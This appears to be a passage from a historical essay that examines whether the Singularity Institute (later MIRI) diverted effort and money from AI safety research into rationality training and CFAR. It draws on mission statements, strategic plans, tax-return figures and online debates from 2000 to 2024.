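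He also thought the staff were more rational than most people, but conceded that he and they had often overestimated themselves and that the institute's leaders had repeatedly been irrational about running it. One reason he gave for helping to launch CFAR was that the staff needed to become more rational and to find out how to produce better rationalists than anybody yet had. On this account, CFAR was an attempt to develop a method, and the institute's own staff were among the people who needed it. That is more modest and more believable than claiming to have the method already, but it also means that in 2012 the institute only hoped that training would work.

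Yudkowsky gave a narrower answer in the discussion under Muehlhauser's reply. He wrote that if his writings on Friendly AI, decision theory and rationality had not persuaded a reader that he could pick good mathematical problems, that reader should probably give to CFAR instead. He also said that running a nonprofit was a separate skill and that he had never claimed to be good at managing people. This answers part of Karnofsky's complaint, since a good theorist can be a bad manager. But Yudkowsky again offered his writings as the evidence, and Karnofsky had already explained why he did not accept them.

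Karnofsky's test was too strict in one respect, since a good basketball coach need not be a good player. Whatever the teachers had achieved themselves, the most important evidence would have been improvement in their students. *Raising the Sanity Waterline* contains a design for collecting such evidence. Yudkowsky imagined teaching students general methods of reasoning without even hinting at religion, since a hint would spoil the experiment, then surveying them five years later to see how many had lost their faith compared with a control group. He offered this as a thought experiment to help readers decide what to teach, but anyone could run the same trial with AI risk in place of religion.

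Choosing what to measure is another problem. A commenter on Muehlhauser's reply pointed out that psychologists test for the most obvious biases, which may not be the most harmful ones. In one famous experiment, people who had just watched a wheel of fortune stop at a high number gave higher estimates of the percentage of United Nations members that are African. The commenter doubted that mistakes like this make anyone's life go badly. Students could therefore score better on the standard tests and still be just as likely to misjudge AI.

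Another LessWrong commenter questioned whether anyone should try to produce clear thinkers, since it might be easier to find people who already disagree with the majority and tend to be right. That would be a return to the 2003 plan. An institute that only wants to find such people can write a good blog and see who turns up, which costs much less than running a residential course.

### Where trained people go

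The institute had evidence that its rationality writing attracted recruits and donors. In its 2009 list of accomplishments, quoted in the MIRI timeline, it called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and said that many participants in its Visiting Fellows Program, begun that year, had first come across the institute through LessWrong. In 2010 Yudkowsky began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction in which Harry has read up on science. At least four of MIRI's major donors in 2013 had first heard of the organisation through it.

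None of this shows that better reasoning leads people to concern about AI risk. Yudkowsky's posts on LessWrong covered Friendly AI as well as probability and bias, so readers met the reasoning and the conclusion together. Under the rules of his own thought experiment, that makes the test invalid. Some readers may have reasoned their way to AI safety, others may have trusted a writer they admired, and others were probably already looking for something of the kind. The difference matters a lot for deciding whether to pay for training, but little for recruiting, since a good researcher is welcome by any route.

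Yudkowsky did not expect everyone to follow him. "You can’t capture all the value you create," he wrote in *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, and he thought that trying to do so could backfire. He proposed that causes with nothing else in common, such as atheism and marijuana legalisation, should each spread a little rationality and share the results. Every cause would lose some of the people it had trained and gain some that others had trained. Participants would have to stop talking about their own cause for a while, "even though it is the best cause ever", and leave arguments about priorities to specialised forums. A group that refused to share could be dropped from the common materials.

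This is an unreliable way to staff AI safety research, because the institute gains recruits in return for those it trains for other causes only if other movements also teach rationality. Yudkowsky called the scheme "idealistic and future-facing". If no other movement joins, the institute's donors are paying to train people for every cause. The small share of graduates who go into AI safety might still be enough if the training is cheap or those graduates are very good.

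In a later argument on LessWrong about CFAR's purpose, one participant said rationality education should help students achieve what they already want, not what the teacher wants for them. Another called this a false choice, because people often act on urges without having worked out their goals, so good teaching may properly change those goals. That is reasonable, but a student who thinks harder about their goals could come to care more about global poverty or their family just as easily as about AI safety.

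A teacher who already knows which goal the students ought to reach will also find it hard to teach impartially. A commenter on *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety* warned of an "enormous temptation" to promote only methods of reasoning that favour that goal. The institute's two aims therefore conflicted, because talking about AI recruits more people but makes general training less trustworthy. The project that Salamon described in 2016 avoids much of this difficulty because its students were to be AI researchers, who already work in the field and don't need to be drawn into it indirectly.

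### Training against research

Even if all of this worked, the institute could have spent the time on research. Karnofsky had complained that its activities did not match its goals, and Muehlhauser answered that serious research had not yet been possible. A Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year and a pool of clever, altruistic people concerned about AI risk, large enough to include a few exceptional mathematicians. The institute had neither, and could get them only by building a movement through LessWrong, the Harry Potter story and the Singularity Summit.

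A commenter asked Muehlhauser how donors could know that their money was not paying for "movement-building" that would never lead to real progress. The commenter argued that Friendly AI is a hard problem and that people who are stuck will naturally settle for something easier. Someone replied that a movement was itself progress for an institute that wanted to persuade people not to build dangerous AI. Another comment, possibly from the first commenter, saw no evidence that anyone likely to build an AI soon had decided against it. The only response was a second-hand report from Muehlhauser that the head of a Google AI team had become more concerned about safety and now supported the institute.

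In 2013, Muehlhauser commented on Joshua Fox's post *The Singularity Wars*, which had argued that the institute's rationality work was a distraction as a strategy. Muehlhauser replied that the work was deliberate, and that the institute had gone back to AI once its new community contained enough people who understood why an AI would need to share the full complexity of human values.

Fox conceded that the rationality work had done "a much better job of bringing in good people" than the website alone. Muehlhauser agreed that the writings on AI had attracted useful recruits, including Fox, "but not enough of them". He added that reading the Sequences had probably improved those recruits' thinking.

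Fox had already granted in his post that the recruiting worked, so he conceded only that the older route would not have done as well. He did not say that the institute had struck the right balance between recruiting and research. Neither he nor Muehlhauser estimated how many recruits the institute had gained or how much research it had given up. The exchange is good evidence that the leadership had a purpose in mind, since Muehlhauser's story agrees with what Yudkowsky had written in 2009, but it is weak evidence that the purpose justified giving up that research.

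A rough calculation shows what they would have needed to know. Suppose that a researcher gives up one year of research in order to teach. The teaching brings *n* people into AI safety research, of whom a share *c* would not otherwise have come. Each of them works for *t* years and gets *q* times as much done in a year as the teacher would have. Teaching then produces more research than it costs if

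*n* × *c* × *t* × *q* > 1.

If four recruits each work for five years at half the teacher's rate, *n* × *t* × *q* is 10, and teaching is worthwhile if more than one in ten of such recruits would have stayed away without it. With a single recruit the product is 2.5, and teaching is worthwhile only if the chance that this person would have stayed away is above 40 per cent. For Fox, who found the website unaided, *c* is zero.

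The numbers are invented, and the formula ignores donors and any advantage in doing research sooner. Still, it shows why the institute's argument is plausible, because one good recruit can contribute several times the research lost to a year of teaching. It also shows that if the teacher is a very productive researcher, teaching could easily lose more research than it gains. The research time given up was largely Yudkowsky's. In 2011 he planned to finish his rationality book, then study mathematics for at least a year, and only then work full-time on the decision theory he thought a safe AI would require. Few people were working on that theory, so any delay to his own work was a serious loss.

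In the 2009 post on common causes, Yudkowsky argued that hearing about one more cause may increase the total people give, because they keep separate mental accounts for different kinds of giving and like to spread their donations. He was answering the objection that a dollar given to one cause is a dollar lost to another. His argument might well be true of small donors, but it doesn't apply to staff hours, which are strictly limited.

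Another argument would justify some training even if it brought in nobody new. In a LessWrong discussion of how talented a Friendly AI team would have to be, one participant said that talent makes both good and bad outcomes more likely, and considered sound judgement, motives and how the team was set up more important. A brilliant researcher with poor judgement might bring dangerous AI closer. If so, a year spent making the existing researchers more careful could be worth more than another year of their research. But this argument supports training a dozen people who already work on the problem, which would not have needed a public programme.

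### Which premises evidence can settle

The institute's records cannot show whether the people who dismissed AI risk were reasoning badly. That depends partly on how large the risk was and how good the arguments for it were at the time, which the two sides disagreed about. Evidence could in principle support or undermine the claim that general faults in reasoning were to blame. If AI researchers began to take AI risk seriously after reading better papers, without any training in rationality, those faults were not the main obstacle.

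The other three premises are matters of fact. Researchers can test whether training changes the way people reason, as long as they have a comparison group and wait long enough. They can also count how many participants went into AI safety, although estimating how many would have gone anyway is difficult and will always involve some guesswork. Accounts and staff plans can show what the institute gave up. In 2012 the institute had decent evidence that writing about rationality attracted useful people, which was all the 2003 plan required, but very little evidence that courses made anyone think better about AI.

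## Plans, mission statements and staff activity, 2000 to 2013

Yudkowsky and his colleagues argued for the rationality work mostly on LessWrong, where many readers were already sympathetic. They also wrote routine documents, including tax forms, a call for interns and a strategic plan. These were not meant to win an argument about drift, so they are better evidence of the institute's aims and how its staff spent their time.

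### The stated purpose

American charities state their main purpose on their annual tax forms. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute changed its statement three times between 2000 and 2013. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) contains another version of the statement. From 2007, the institute used the term "Artificial General Intelligence", which means AI that can handle roughly the full range of problems that people can.

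| Year | Stated purpose | Room for rationality training |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" | Only as a means |
| 2007 | "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" | Only as a means |
| 2010 | Develop the theory of safe self-improving AI; support research and "foster the creation of a research community"; "otherwise improve the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances" | A great deal |
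| 2011 (plan) | "To ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society" | As much as serves that outcome |
| 2013 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact", through research, raising awareness, giving advice and, "as necessary", building one | Little, since none of the four activities is training |

None of these statements mentions teaching people to reason. Under the 2000 and 2007 wordings, a course could serve the mission only as a way to find or improve the people who would build the AI. The 2010 wording was looser, since a course might well help to create a research community, and one could defend almost any worthwhile activity as improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology.

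At the time of the 2010 change, LessWrong was running and the institute had hosted a summer of visiting researchers, so the clause about a research community described something that already existed. The first rationality camps had not yet taken place. Whoever drafted the catch-all clause may have had training in mind, or may just have wanted to allow for other activities.

The largest change in the wording was about building AI, not about rationality. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, from April 2001, Yudkowsky wrote that the institute's long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by building a "seed AI", one that could understand and improve itself. By 2013, the institute listed building an AI last among four activities, and would do it only if necessary. It now wanted AI to turn out well, whoever built it. An organisation with that aim has much more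 reason to influence other people. But the institute had some interest in doing so from the start. In the 2001 announcement, Yudkowsky reported that it was beginning to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other AI projects.

The institute described itself more loosely on its website. MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an overview of its case, lists its activities as "research, education, and conferences". The page uses the new name, but the mention of conferences suggests the wording dates from before the institute sold its own conferences. "Education" could include a rationality course or just mean telling the public about AI.

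### From programming to essays

In its first years the institute mostly did the work described in its tax forms. In July 2001 it began to develop Flare, a programming language for AI, which it abandoned in 2003. Yudkowsky wrote long papers on how to design a Friendly AI. According to *SIAI* (2011), a LessWrong user's review of eight years of the tax forms, the institute paid him through grants for AI research until 2005 and then switched to an ordinary salary. The switch was probably only bookkeeping, but it means the forms stop showing what he worked on in the year the rationality blogging began.

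Yudkowsky, the institute's chief theorist, published his early essays, many of them about evidence and bias, on Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson launched in November 2006. He finished the main series, known as the Sequences, on LessWrong in April 2009. He later recalled leaving the running of the institute to others while he wrote them. At another point, he spent a year working on Friendly AI with a collaborator. The institute continued to support technical work while he wrote the essays. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, became director of research in 2007, and in 2008 the institute helped to found OpenCog, a general AI project that had eleven interns that summer.

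The next programme mixed the two kinds of work. In the summer of 2009, fifteen LessWrong readers gathered in a house in Santa Clara to work on the institute's projects. That December, in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, Salamon (2009) invited others to come at any time of year, with free board and lodging. Her sample of current projects included research on decision theory and the foundations of AI, a forecasting website, popular articles and videos, "writing good LW posts", and academic papers on AI risk.

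Applicants had to be capable, care about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) and aspire to rationality. "Dazzling brilliance at math or philosophy" was one of fourteen optional advantages, alongside extraversion and a legal background, so the institute was not looking only for mathematicians.

A Swedish software developer who had spent five weeks there in the summer described working on a conference website, the forecasting project and papers with two colleagues, as well as reading a lot and playing some games. The programme also produced research. For 2009, *SIAI* lists five papers and five talks by fellows and staff, most of them about AI. One of the papers, by visiting fellow Peter de Blanc, was on a mathematical problem with expected utility in very general AI designs. Four of the talks took place at the institute's own conference.

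A former participant recalled in 2012 that the organisers had scored fellows on an internal points system centred on LessWrong karma (readers' votes on posts and comments) and conference papers. By this account, the only administrative work that earned points was cleaning the house or giving people lifts. This is one person's memory, given during an argument, but it fits Salamon's list, in which blog posts were projects like any other. The points system also resembles the commission in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, since votes arrive within hours and are easy to count, while it may take years to find out whether a paper on decision theory was any good.

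In reply to Salamon's call, an eighteen-year-old who had dropped out of high school asked which skills would make someone useful to the institute. Salamon put work on rationality first, ahead of mathematics, physics, programming or philosophy. She gave this advice about a year and a half before the first camp, so at least one senior staff member already considered better reasoning the main qualification for the job.

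### The Singularity Summit

The Summit took the institute in a different direction. It began in May 2006 as a free one-day event at Stanford University and ran every year until 2012. The institute started charging for entry in 2008, and the conference was making a small surplus by 2010. About 1,000 people were attending by 2011. The subjects went well beyond safe AI, and in 2012 they included neuroscience and human enhancement.

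In its plan, the Singularity Institute justified the Summit by its results for the institute's original aim. It named three speakers, David Chalmers, Steve Omohundro and James Miller, who later produced important work on the institute's subject. This was the right kind of result to count, although three is a small number for an annual conference and some of the speakers might have done the work anyway.

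The conference may also have attracted backers who did not share the institute's views on AI. Karnofsky had watched Peter Thiel, a major donor, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil speak at Summits, and he thought both disagreed with the institute. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique* he suggested that they might support it because of the Summit or out of a general interest in ambitious technology. If he was right, the institute was somewhat like Selznick's Tennessee Valley Authority, which depended on allies with aims of their own.

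The August 2011 plan made the Summit one of four top priorities. The institute planned to find corporate sponsors and to expand the event abroad, perhaps to Australia, if that would be profitable. On 6 December 2012, Singularity University announced that it had bought the Summit. Michael Anissimov, who had long handled the institute's advocacy and media work, left the following month. Programme income fell from 18 per cent of revenue in 2012 to 0.1 per cent in 2013, according to tax data in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

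The Summit was growing and brought in money and attention, so its sale is some of the best evidence that the institute's leaders would not keep an activity for those benefits alone. The institute was paid for the Summit, which made selling it less of a sacrifice than closing it would have been. The sale also shows that a written plan can be a poor forecast, since nothing in the 2011 document suggests that the institute was thinking of selling.

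### Camps, a legal shell and a plan

Karnofsky (2011) published notes of a February interview in which staff described their current work, none of which was teaching a course in reasoning. Salamon and three others were preparing academic papers or demonstrations for an AI conference. Yudkowsky was turning the Sequences into two books on rationality. Jasen Murray was running the Fellows programme, whose members were working on models of friendliness and on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humanity sees no sign of other civilisations.

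Michael Vassar, the president, wanted to set up a "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of experts who would make sense of the research on practical but confusing subjects such as nutrition. This plan was further from AI safety than LessWrong was. Staff told Karnofsky that Vassar was interested in moving the institute towards important problems "in the world beyond AI". They also said the group would demonstrate the institute's general competence and might end up outside the institute.

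This would have been a real change of mission, but it did not happen. The group is not among the strategies or priorities in the August plan. Vassar, the institute's president, had wanted a wider mission than the institute was willing to adopt, or at least than it managed to adopt before he left. In 2012 he left to co-found MetaMed, a rather similar idea, which reviewed medical research for wealthy clients.

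In a comment on the notes, Murray, the organiser, added that the current Fellows programme would finish at the end of March and that the next programme would be a "Rationality Bootcamp", a summer course in reasoning. Fellows had been formalising a decision theory, so the change replaced technical research with rationality training, though only partly, because they had also written blog posts and built websites. This is the clearest record of the change from these years.

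The announcements listed in the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* show a small change in how Salamon presented the minicamps. In April 2011 she advertised one on "Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk", and in March 2012 she advertised three more on "Rationality and Awesomeness". The titles do not show what the instructors taught, and a teacher might understandably leave existential risk out of an advertisement. Even so, the omission is what one would expect if the programme was becoming a general school.

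The tax authorities approved CFAR's legal shell, the Feynman Foundation, as a charity on 26 July 2011. In its strategic plan that August, the institute saw an opportunity to "spin off rationality training to another organization" so that it could concentrate on Friendly AI research. The plan's first item for improving how the institute functioned was to encourage a new organisation to take over from the minicamp and the Boot Camp.

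The stated purpose of the split was to protect the research. The institute decided to stop running rationality camps within about three months of starting its first one, which is hard to reconcile with a slow, unnoticed drift into teaching.

The plan moved the courses out but kept much of the rest. The institute still meant to recruit through LessWrong, provide materials for readers' local meetings and publish Yudkowsky's books. It wanted a "larger community of critical thinkers" to draw on for staff, projects and donations. Of the twenty numbered items under the plan's three core strategies, four concern research, nine concern people, money and publicity, and seven concern administration. Research makes up a smaller share of the list than a reader might expect from a research institute, though the number of items is a poor measure of hours, since "solve open problems" and "design a better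 website" each count as one item.

The planned order of work is more informative. If fundraising stayed level, Yudkowsky would finish his rationality books and then "return to Friendly AI research". Two plans would have to wait until income grew: hiring two more full-time researchers, and running a two-week summer programme where winners of mathematics and computing competitions would learn decision theory and try some research themselves. That programme would have served the original aim more directly than the general minicamps that had already taken place, because the institute could have watched the students do the work it needed.

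### Karnofsky's charge

In May 2012 Karnofsky criticised the institute for a mismatch between its goals and its activities. It wanted to build a Friendly AI, or to develop theory that would help others build one, but it seemed to him that "most of its time goes to activities other than developing AI or theory". He thought the staff published little for their number and seemed more interested in LessWrong posts and "rationality training". He also thought, judging by the strategic plan, that Yudkowsky was busy writing popular books.

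He considered the defence that better reasoning in general would eventually bring the institute more and better support. If so, he argued, the institute had even more reason to test whether its people were unusually rational, and he saw no sign that it was doing so. He also found the plan nearly useless for judging progress, because its goals were either trivial, such as a new website, or vague, such as publishing more papers.

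How accurate the charge was depends on what counts as theory. Judging by the February 2011 list, it clearly applied to Yudkowsky and Vassar, but it is less fair to the four people preparing papers and demonstrations about AI for academics. However, staff had told Karnofsky that the purpose of publishing was largely prestige and contact with other intellectuals, and a paper explaining AI risk to philosophers does little to help anyone design a safe AI. "Most of its time" was about right for early 2011 if such papers count as outreach, but an exaggeration if they count as research.

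*SIAI* was written by a friendlier reader, who also had trouble seeing the research. Before looking at the institute's accounts, this donor had become interested in it through the Visiting Fellows and the Boot Camp, and had pledged to pay for someone to attend a minicamp. After going through the tax forms, the donor decided to give more and praised the Summit in particular. But *SIAI* also suggested that the institute tell people what Yudkowsky and the other research fellows were working on. If many donors could see the camps and the conference more clearly than the research, the institute had an incentive to run more camps and conferences.

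Muehlhauser replied that the institute was already improving its management, and that serious research had needed a larger movement first. The charge about training was somewhat out of date, and Karnofsky himself mentioned that the institute was "in the process of spinning off" a group to do it. When the critique appeared on 11 May, the legal shell had existed for almost ten months, the strategic plan was nine months old, and the institute had announced CFAR's name in a progress report three days earlier.

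The institute had decided to leave training to someone else, but the separation had not got very far. A minicamp opened on the day the critique appeared, and Muehlhauser excused a short reply from Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, by saying that Yudkowsky was busy there.

### The turn to mathematics

The institute narrowed its work over the next nine months. The Feynman Foundation took the name Center for Applied Rationality in July 2012. In November the institute held its first Workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection, an eight-day meeting on how an AI might reason reliably, including about itself. The institute sold the Summit in December, and in January it renamed itself after the mathematical work it had already begun.

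Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is a transcript of an October 2013 discussion in which Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky explained their plans to Karnofsky and two researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Yudkowsky said civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem on its own, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". MIRI's tactics were to hold research workshops and "factor out community growth stuff to CFAR as much as possible".

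Muehlhauser acknowledged that "for most of MIRI's history, we were in fact busy" with other efforts. His examples were strategic research, community-building and rationality training, which he said other groups, including CFAR, were now doing. This admission by MIRI's head broadly supports Karnofsky's complaint, but it does not show that rationality training alone took up most of those years. Strategic research, meaning work on how and when advanced AI might arrive and what to do about it, is much closer to the original aim than a minicamp is.

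He had switched from strategic to technical research only in early 2013. One reason was that nobody else would make the technical progress. Another was that some strategic questions could not be answered from a "philosopher's chair" and would become clear only when people tried to build the systems. He also found that technical problems attracted cleverer people than strategy did, and that universities took technical work more seriously.

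The last two reasons concern recruitment and reputation, which had also motivated the rationality work. MIRI was still looking for people, but it thought it had found a better way to attract them. When Karnofsky suggested that MIRI had a dual goal, to do useful work and to attract the right community, Yudkowsky replied, "I guess so." He added that he wanted a community of people who would do the research themselves, and that he had little hope of handing results to a careless AI project at the last minute. Steinhardt questioned whether mathematicians had the best mix of skills for the job. By late 2013, these critics and MIRI were arguing over whom to recruit, and general training in reasoning had largely dropped out of the discussion.

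The narrowing was incomplete. At the same meeting, Muehlhauser still listed "community building stuff" among the things he and the administrative staff did. MIRI also published 19 interviews with experts in 2013 and 56 in 2014, on subjects that included AI strategy, before he gave them a lower priority because of diminishing returns. Interviews are easy to produce and easy for supporters to see, so his decision to cut them back suggests that by 2014 he was judging such work by more than its popularity.

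### What the records can show about motives

The dates in these records rule out two explanations for the decision to split off the training. Karnofsky's May 2012 critique cannot have caused it, because the institute had published the decision in August 2011. The split also began before Muehlhauser became executive director in November 2011, although people often credit him with the change of focus. Outside pressure could still have played a part. Karnofsky had told the staff in February 2011 that he doubted they had the right team or the right approach, and his notes came out about a month before the first minicamp.

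The records contain much less evidence of people's motives than of their actions. The strategic plan gives concentration on research as the reason for the split, but the plan was public, and donors to an AI institute would have wanted to hear that reason whether or not it was the main one. The people who ran the camps may have wanted independence just as much. If both motives were present, nobody would have needed to decide which one counted.

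Recollections are also inconclusive, as two people who knew the small Visiting Fellows programme disagreed within three years about its purpose. In the 2012 discussion of Karnofsky's critique, one recalled that a main purpose had been to prepare people for useful roles, including replacing the institute's managers. The other, the former participant who described the points system, had never heard of this purpose and thought the first person was imagining it afterwards because some of the fellows had in fact ended up in charge.

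Muehlhauser's 2013 claim that the rationality work had been deliberate is open to the same suspicion, since he made it after the recruits had arrived. It holds up somewhat better, because documents written before the results were known support it. In 2009 Salamon asked for people who aspired to rationality and cared about existential risk, and the 2011 plan described the LessWrong community as a source of talent and funding. These documents show that the staff had a purpose for the community while they were building it, but not that anyone had decided how much of the institute's effort it should take or what result would have led them to stop.

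On the first of the four questions, the institute's stated aim changed from building a safe AI to making sure that smarter-than-human AI turned out well. Between 2010 and 2012 the official wording was loose enough to permit nearly anything, but the institute never declared rationality training a goal in its own right. In 2011 it wrote that it planned to hand the training over to others.

From about 2006, the institute shifted its effort from theory and programming towards essays, community and events. This shift peaked in the summer of 2011, and the institute began to move back in late 2012. The courses were a small part of the shift. They took up about ten weeks of 2011, and the institute's minicamps added two long weekends and a week in 2012. Yudkowsky spent much of his time from 2006 until at least 2011 writing about rationality, first essays and then books. Most of the shift therefore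 happened before the institute ran its first camp, and splitting off CFAR could not by itself reverse it.

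## Budgets and staff time: did training take resources from research?

The institute's 2011 courses took only about ten weeks, but a short course can take months to prepare, and a donor who pays for it may give less to research. The two organisations' tax returns and one large funder's published reasoning provide fairly good evidence about the money. There is much less evidence about staff time, which was probably the greater loss to research.

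### Diverted and additional resources

Money spent on training is *diverted* if it would otherwise have gone to the original work, and *additional* if it would not. If a manager at a software firm pays $3,900 for a workshop to make better decisions at work, and she would never have given to AI research, the whole fee is additional. A donor who has been giving the institute $1,000 a year might send CFAR $1,000 and cut the gift to the institute to $700. Then $300 of the money sent to CFAR is diverted and $700 is additional. CFAR's accounts don't show this split, because they would look the same if the donor had stopped giving to the institute altogether.

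Similarly, training takes staff time from research only if the staff would otherwise have spent that time on research. When CFAR hires an events organiser with no interest in AI, no research time is lost. But if a decision theorist spends a month writing exercises, that is a month less research, unless the theorist would have spent it on something else, such as fundraising.

### What the tax returns show

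The figures below, in thousands of dollars, come from ProPublica's extracts of the institute's returns and from ProPublica's *Center For Applied Rationality*, except for 2009. The 2009 figure is for gross receipts, and the institute's chief operating officer sent it to Karnofsky. "Fees" means the income listed in the returns as programme service revenue, which includes conference tickets and course fees.

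| Year | Institute/MIRI income | of which fees | Institute/MIRI spending | CFAR income | of which fees | CFAR spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 632 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2010 | 915 | 159 | 645 | – | – | – |
| 2011 | 946 | 282 | 956 | – | – | – |
| 2012 | 1,634 | 295 | 1,314 | 90 | 20 | 3 |
| 2013 | 1,722 | 1 | 702 | 561 | 215 | 644 |
| 2014 | 1,128 | 7 | 948 | 942 | 84 | 818 |
| 2016 | 2,359 | 13 | 1,765 | 1,979 | 252 | 1,312 |
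| 2018 | 5,708 | 30 | 3,661 | 3,859 | 140 | 2,330 |
| 2020 | 7,840 | 13 | 7,716 | 2,323 | 484 | 1,967 |
| 2023 | 1,863 | 0 | 6,883 | 9,087 | 13 | 9,407 |
| 2024 | 1,535 | 0 | 6,509 | – | – | – |

These extracts do not divide spending between research, training and events. *SIAI*, written by a donor who had the full returns up to 2009, could not properly separate the three either. Programme expenses combined the Singularity Summit with the Visiting Fellows, and the institute had spread the $101,577 cost of the 2007 Summit over several headings.

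The early figures also call for some caution. The institute reported a theft of $118,803 in 2009. In 2012 someone at the institute wrote, in the discussion of *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, that it could not afford to have its books cleaned up and audited. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists an accountant's review for 2012 as its earliest report, and full audits only from 2016.

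The cost of the Fellows programme allows a rough estimate of what training cost. In February 2011 the programme cost about $15,000 a month, mostly for board, lodging and small stipends. If the summer's courses cost the same per month, ten weeks would have cost about $35,000, or less than 4 per cent of the institute's spending that year. The courses may have had more participants, but even twice that amount would have been much less than the institute lost in the theft.

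Training probably cost more in 2012. CFAR's future staff ran three minicamps and helped with a summer school that year, but CFAR spent only $3,219, so the Singularity Institute presumably paid for most of the training. The institute's spending fell by $612,000 the next year. Part of the fall came from selling the Summit, which probably cost about $295,000 in 2012, since it brought in that much in fees and roughly covered its costs. If research spending stayed level, this leaves about $317,000, or a quarter of the institute's 2012 budget, for training and everything else it gave up. This guess depends on both assumptions, but it suggests that training had become a substantial expense by the time CFAR took it over.

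In its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the Singularity Institute told supporters that it had "largely focused on movement-building" for twelve years. It said it had not neglected research, citing more than 30 published papers, and promised that "a much larger share" of the funds it raised would go to research in 2013.

When a budget shrinks, research can take a larger share of it without getting much more money. If research had taken 30 per cent of spending in 2012 and 60 per cent in 2013 (both percentages are invented), spending on research would have risen only from $394,000 to $421,000.

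CFAR's totals for later years greatly overstate the cost of training. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022 lists two programmes, one costing $8,968,694 and the other $957,491. The larger is almost certainly Lightcone, a project that runs LessWrong and hosts AI researchers, since CFAR bought a hotel for it that year. Workshops and the research behind them would then account for about a tenth of programme spending. By 2024, MIRI no longer listed training as a programme. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) describes only research and outreach, which together cost about $5 million.

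### Who paid for CFAR

Donors paid for most of CFAR's work, going by its reported income. From 2012 to 2020 it reported $14.3 million, of which $12.2 million came from contributions and $1.9 million, or 13 per cent, from fees.

However, the fee figures are probably too low. According to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, CFAR ran nine main workshops in 2014 and four in 2015, yet it reported fees of $84,147 in 2014 and $243,914 in 2015. At $3,900 per person, the 2014 fees would cover about 22 participants, fewer than usually attended a single workshop. Either CFAR counted many of the fees as contributions, which seems more likely, or almost everyone attended free or at a heavy discount.

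CFAR's largest identifiable funder was Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It gave CFAR three grants for general support: $1,035,000 over two years in 2016, $1,000,000 over two years in 2018, and an exit grant of $375,000 in 2020, meant to cover about a year of operating support. It also gave $1,204,000 between 2016 and 2018 for summer schools for mathematically gifted teenagers. If CFAR received all of this money by the end of 2020, Open Philanthropy supplied about 35 per cent of CFAR's contributions from 2016 onwards.

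The other $6.6 million or so came from individuals and smaller grant-makers. CFAR's 2017 fundraiser brought in $759,829. It held no fundraiser in 2018 and then ran short of money. The Long-Term Future Fund, which funds work on humanity's long-run survival, gave it $150,000 to avoid major cuts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave another $260,000 in 2019.

In its published reasons for the 2016 grant, Open Philanthropy said it thought CFAR's management and operations fell below the standard it normally expected, but that CFAR had already had some success in attracting talented people to causes such as AI risk. About 70 per cent of the money was for improvements to the organisation, such as higher salaries, an operations employee and outsourced accounting. Another $100,000 was for workshop scholarships. Before deciding on renewal, Open Philanthropy planned to check whether CFAR had published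 figures on its impact, especially on alumni who had changed their career plans.

CFAR's biggest backer paid for it mainly as a source of people, and wanted it to count them. This weighs against the prediction from resource dependence theory that customers' money would shift the training towards what customers liked. Fees may have had that effect in CFAR's first few years, when it had no large grants, but it isn't clear that they did after 2016.

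### Could the money have paid for research?

Most of the workshop fees could not have gone to research instead. Some participants might have donated the money to MIRI if there had been no workshop, but few people treat a course and a donation as alternatives. Donations to the training organisation are harder to classify, because it shared some donors with MIRI.

MIRI names twelve contributors who have each given it at least $500,000. At least two of them, Open Philanthropy and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, also funded CFAR. Tallinn had supported the institute before the split, and in the winter of 2010–11 he and Edwin Evans, another donor, matched gifts to it up to $125,000. According to CFAR's *Official Records*, 975 people and organisations had given to it, besides several institutional grants. Nobody has published a comparison of the full lists, and even a complete overlap would not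 show that donors had diverted money from MIRI to CFAR, since a donor can support both without giving less to either.

It seems unlikely that Open Philanthropy's million-dollar grant to CFAR in 2016 took money from MIRI. The grant was one of a small number meant to expand the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good, and Open Philanthropy evaluated MIRI separately. It limited its support for MIRI that year because of its opinion of MIRI's research. Without CFAR, the money would more likely have gone to another community group than to MIRI.

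Some of CFAR's income was certainly available for research, because it came from MIRI, which CFAR lists among its recent grant-makers for programmes aimed at AI safety researchers. MIRI could have spent that money on its own staff but chose to pay for recruitment and training. This is diversion by the definition above, but it was a deliberate choice by the organisation with the most reason to care about the research.

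Diverting money to training harms research only if the research could have used it. Before 2012 the Singularity Institute was often short of money. At the end of 2011 it had net assets of $430,443, less than six months' spending. In its August 2011 plan, it wanted lines of credit to get through "recurring cash-flow pinches" over payroll and venue hire. Under the same plan, it would have used part of an extra $500,000 a year to hire two more researchers. A few tens of thousands of dollars for a summer camp therefore mattered more to the institute than the percentage suggests.

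MIRI's staff told Karnofsky in February 2011 that they had no immediate plans for more funding and were still laying the groundwork for a Friendly AI project. In December 2012 they wrote that qualified researchers were now available "if we can afford to hire them". In 2013 it took in $1.02 million more than it spent.

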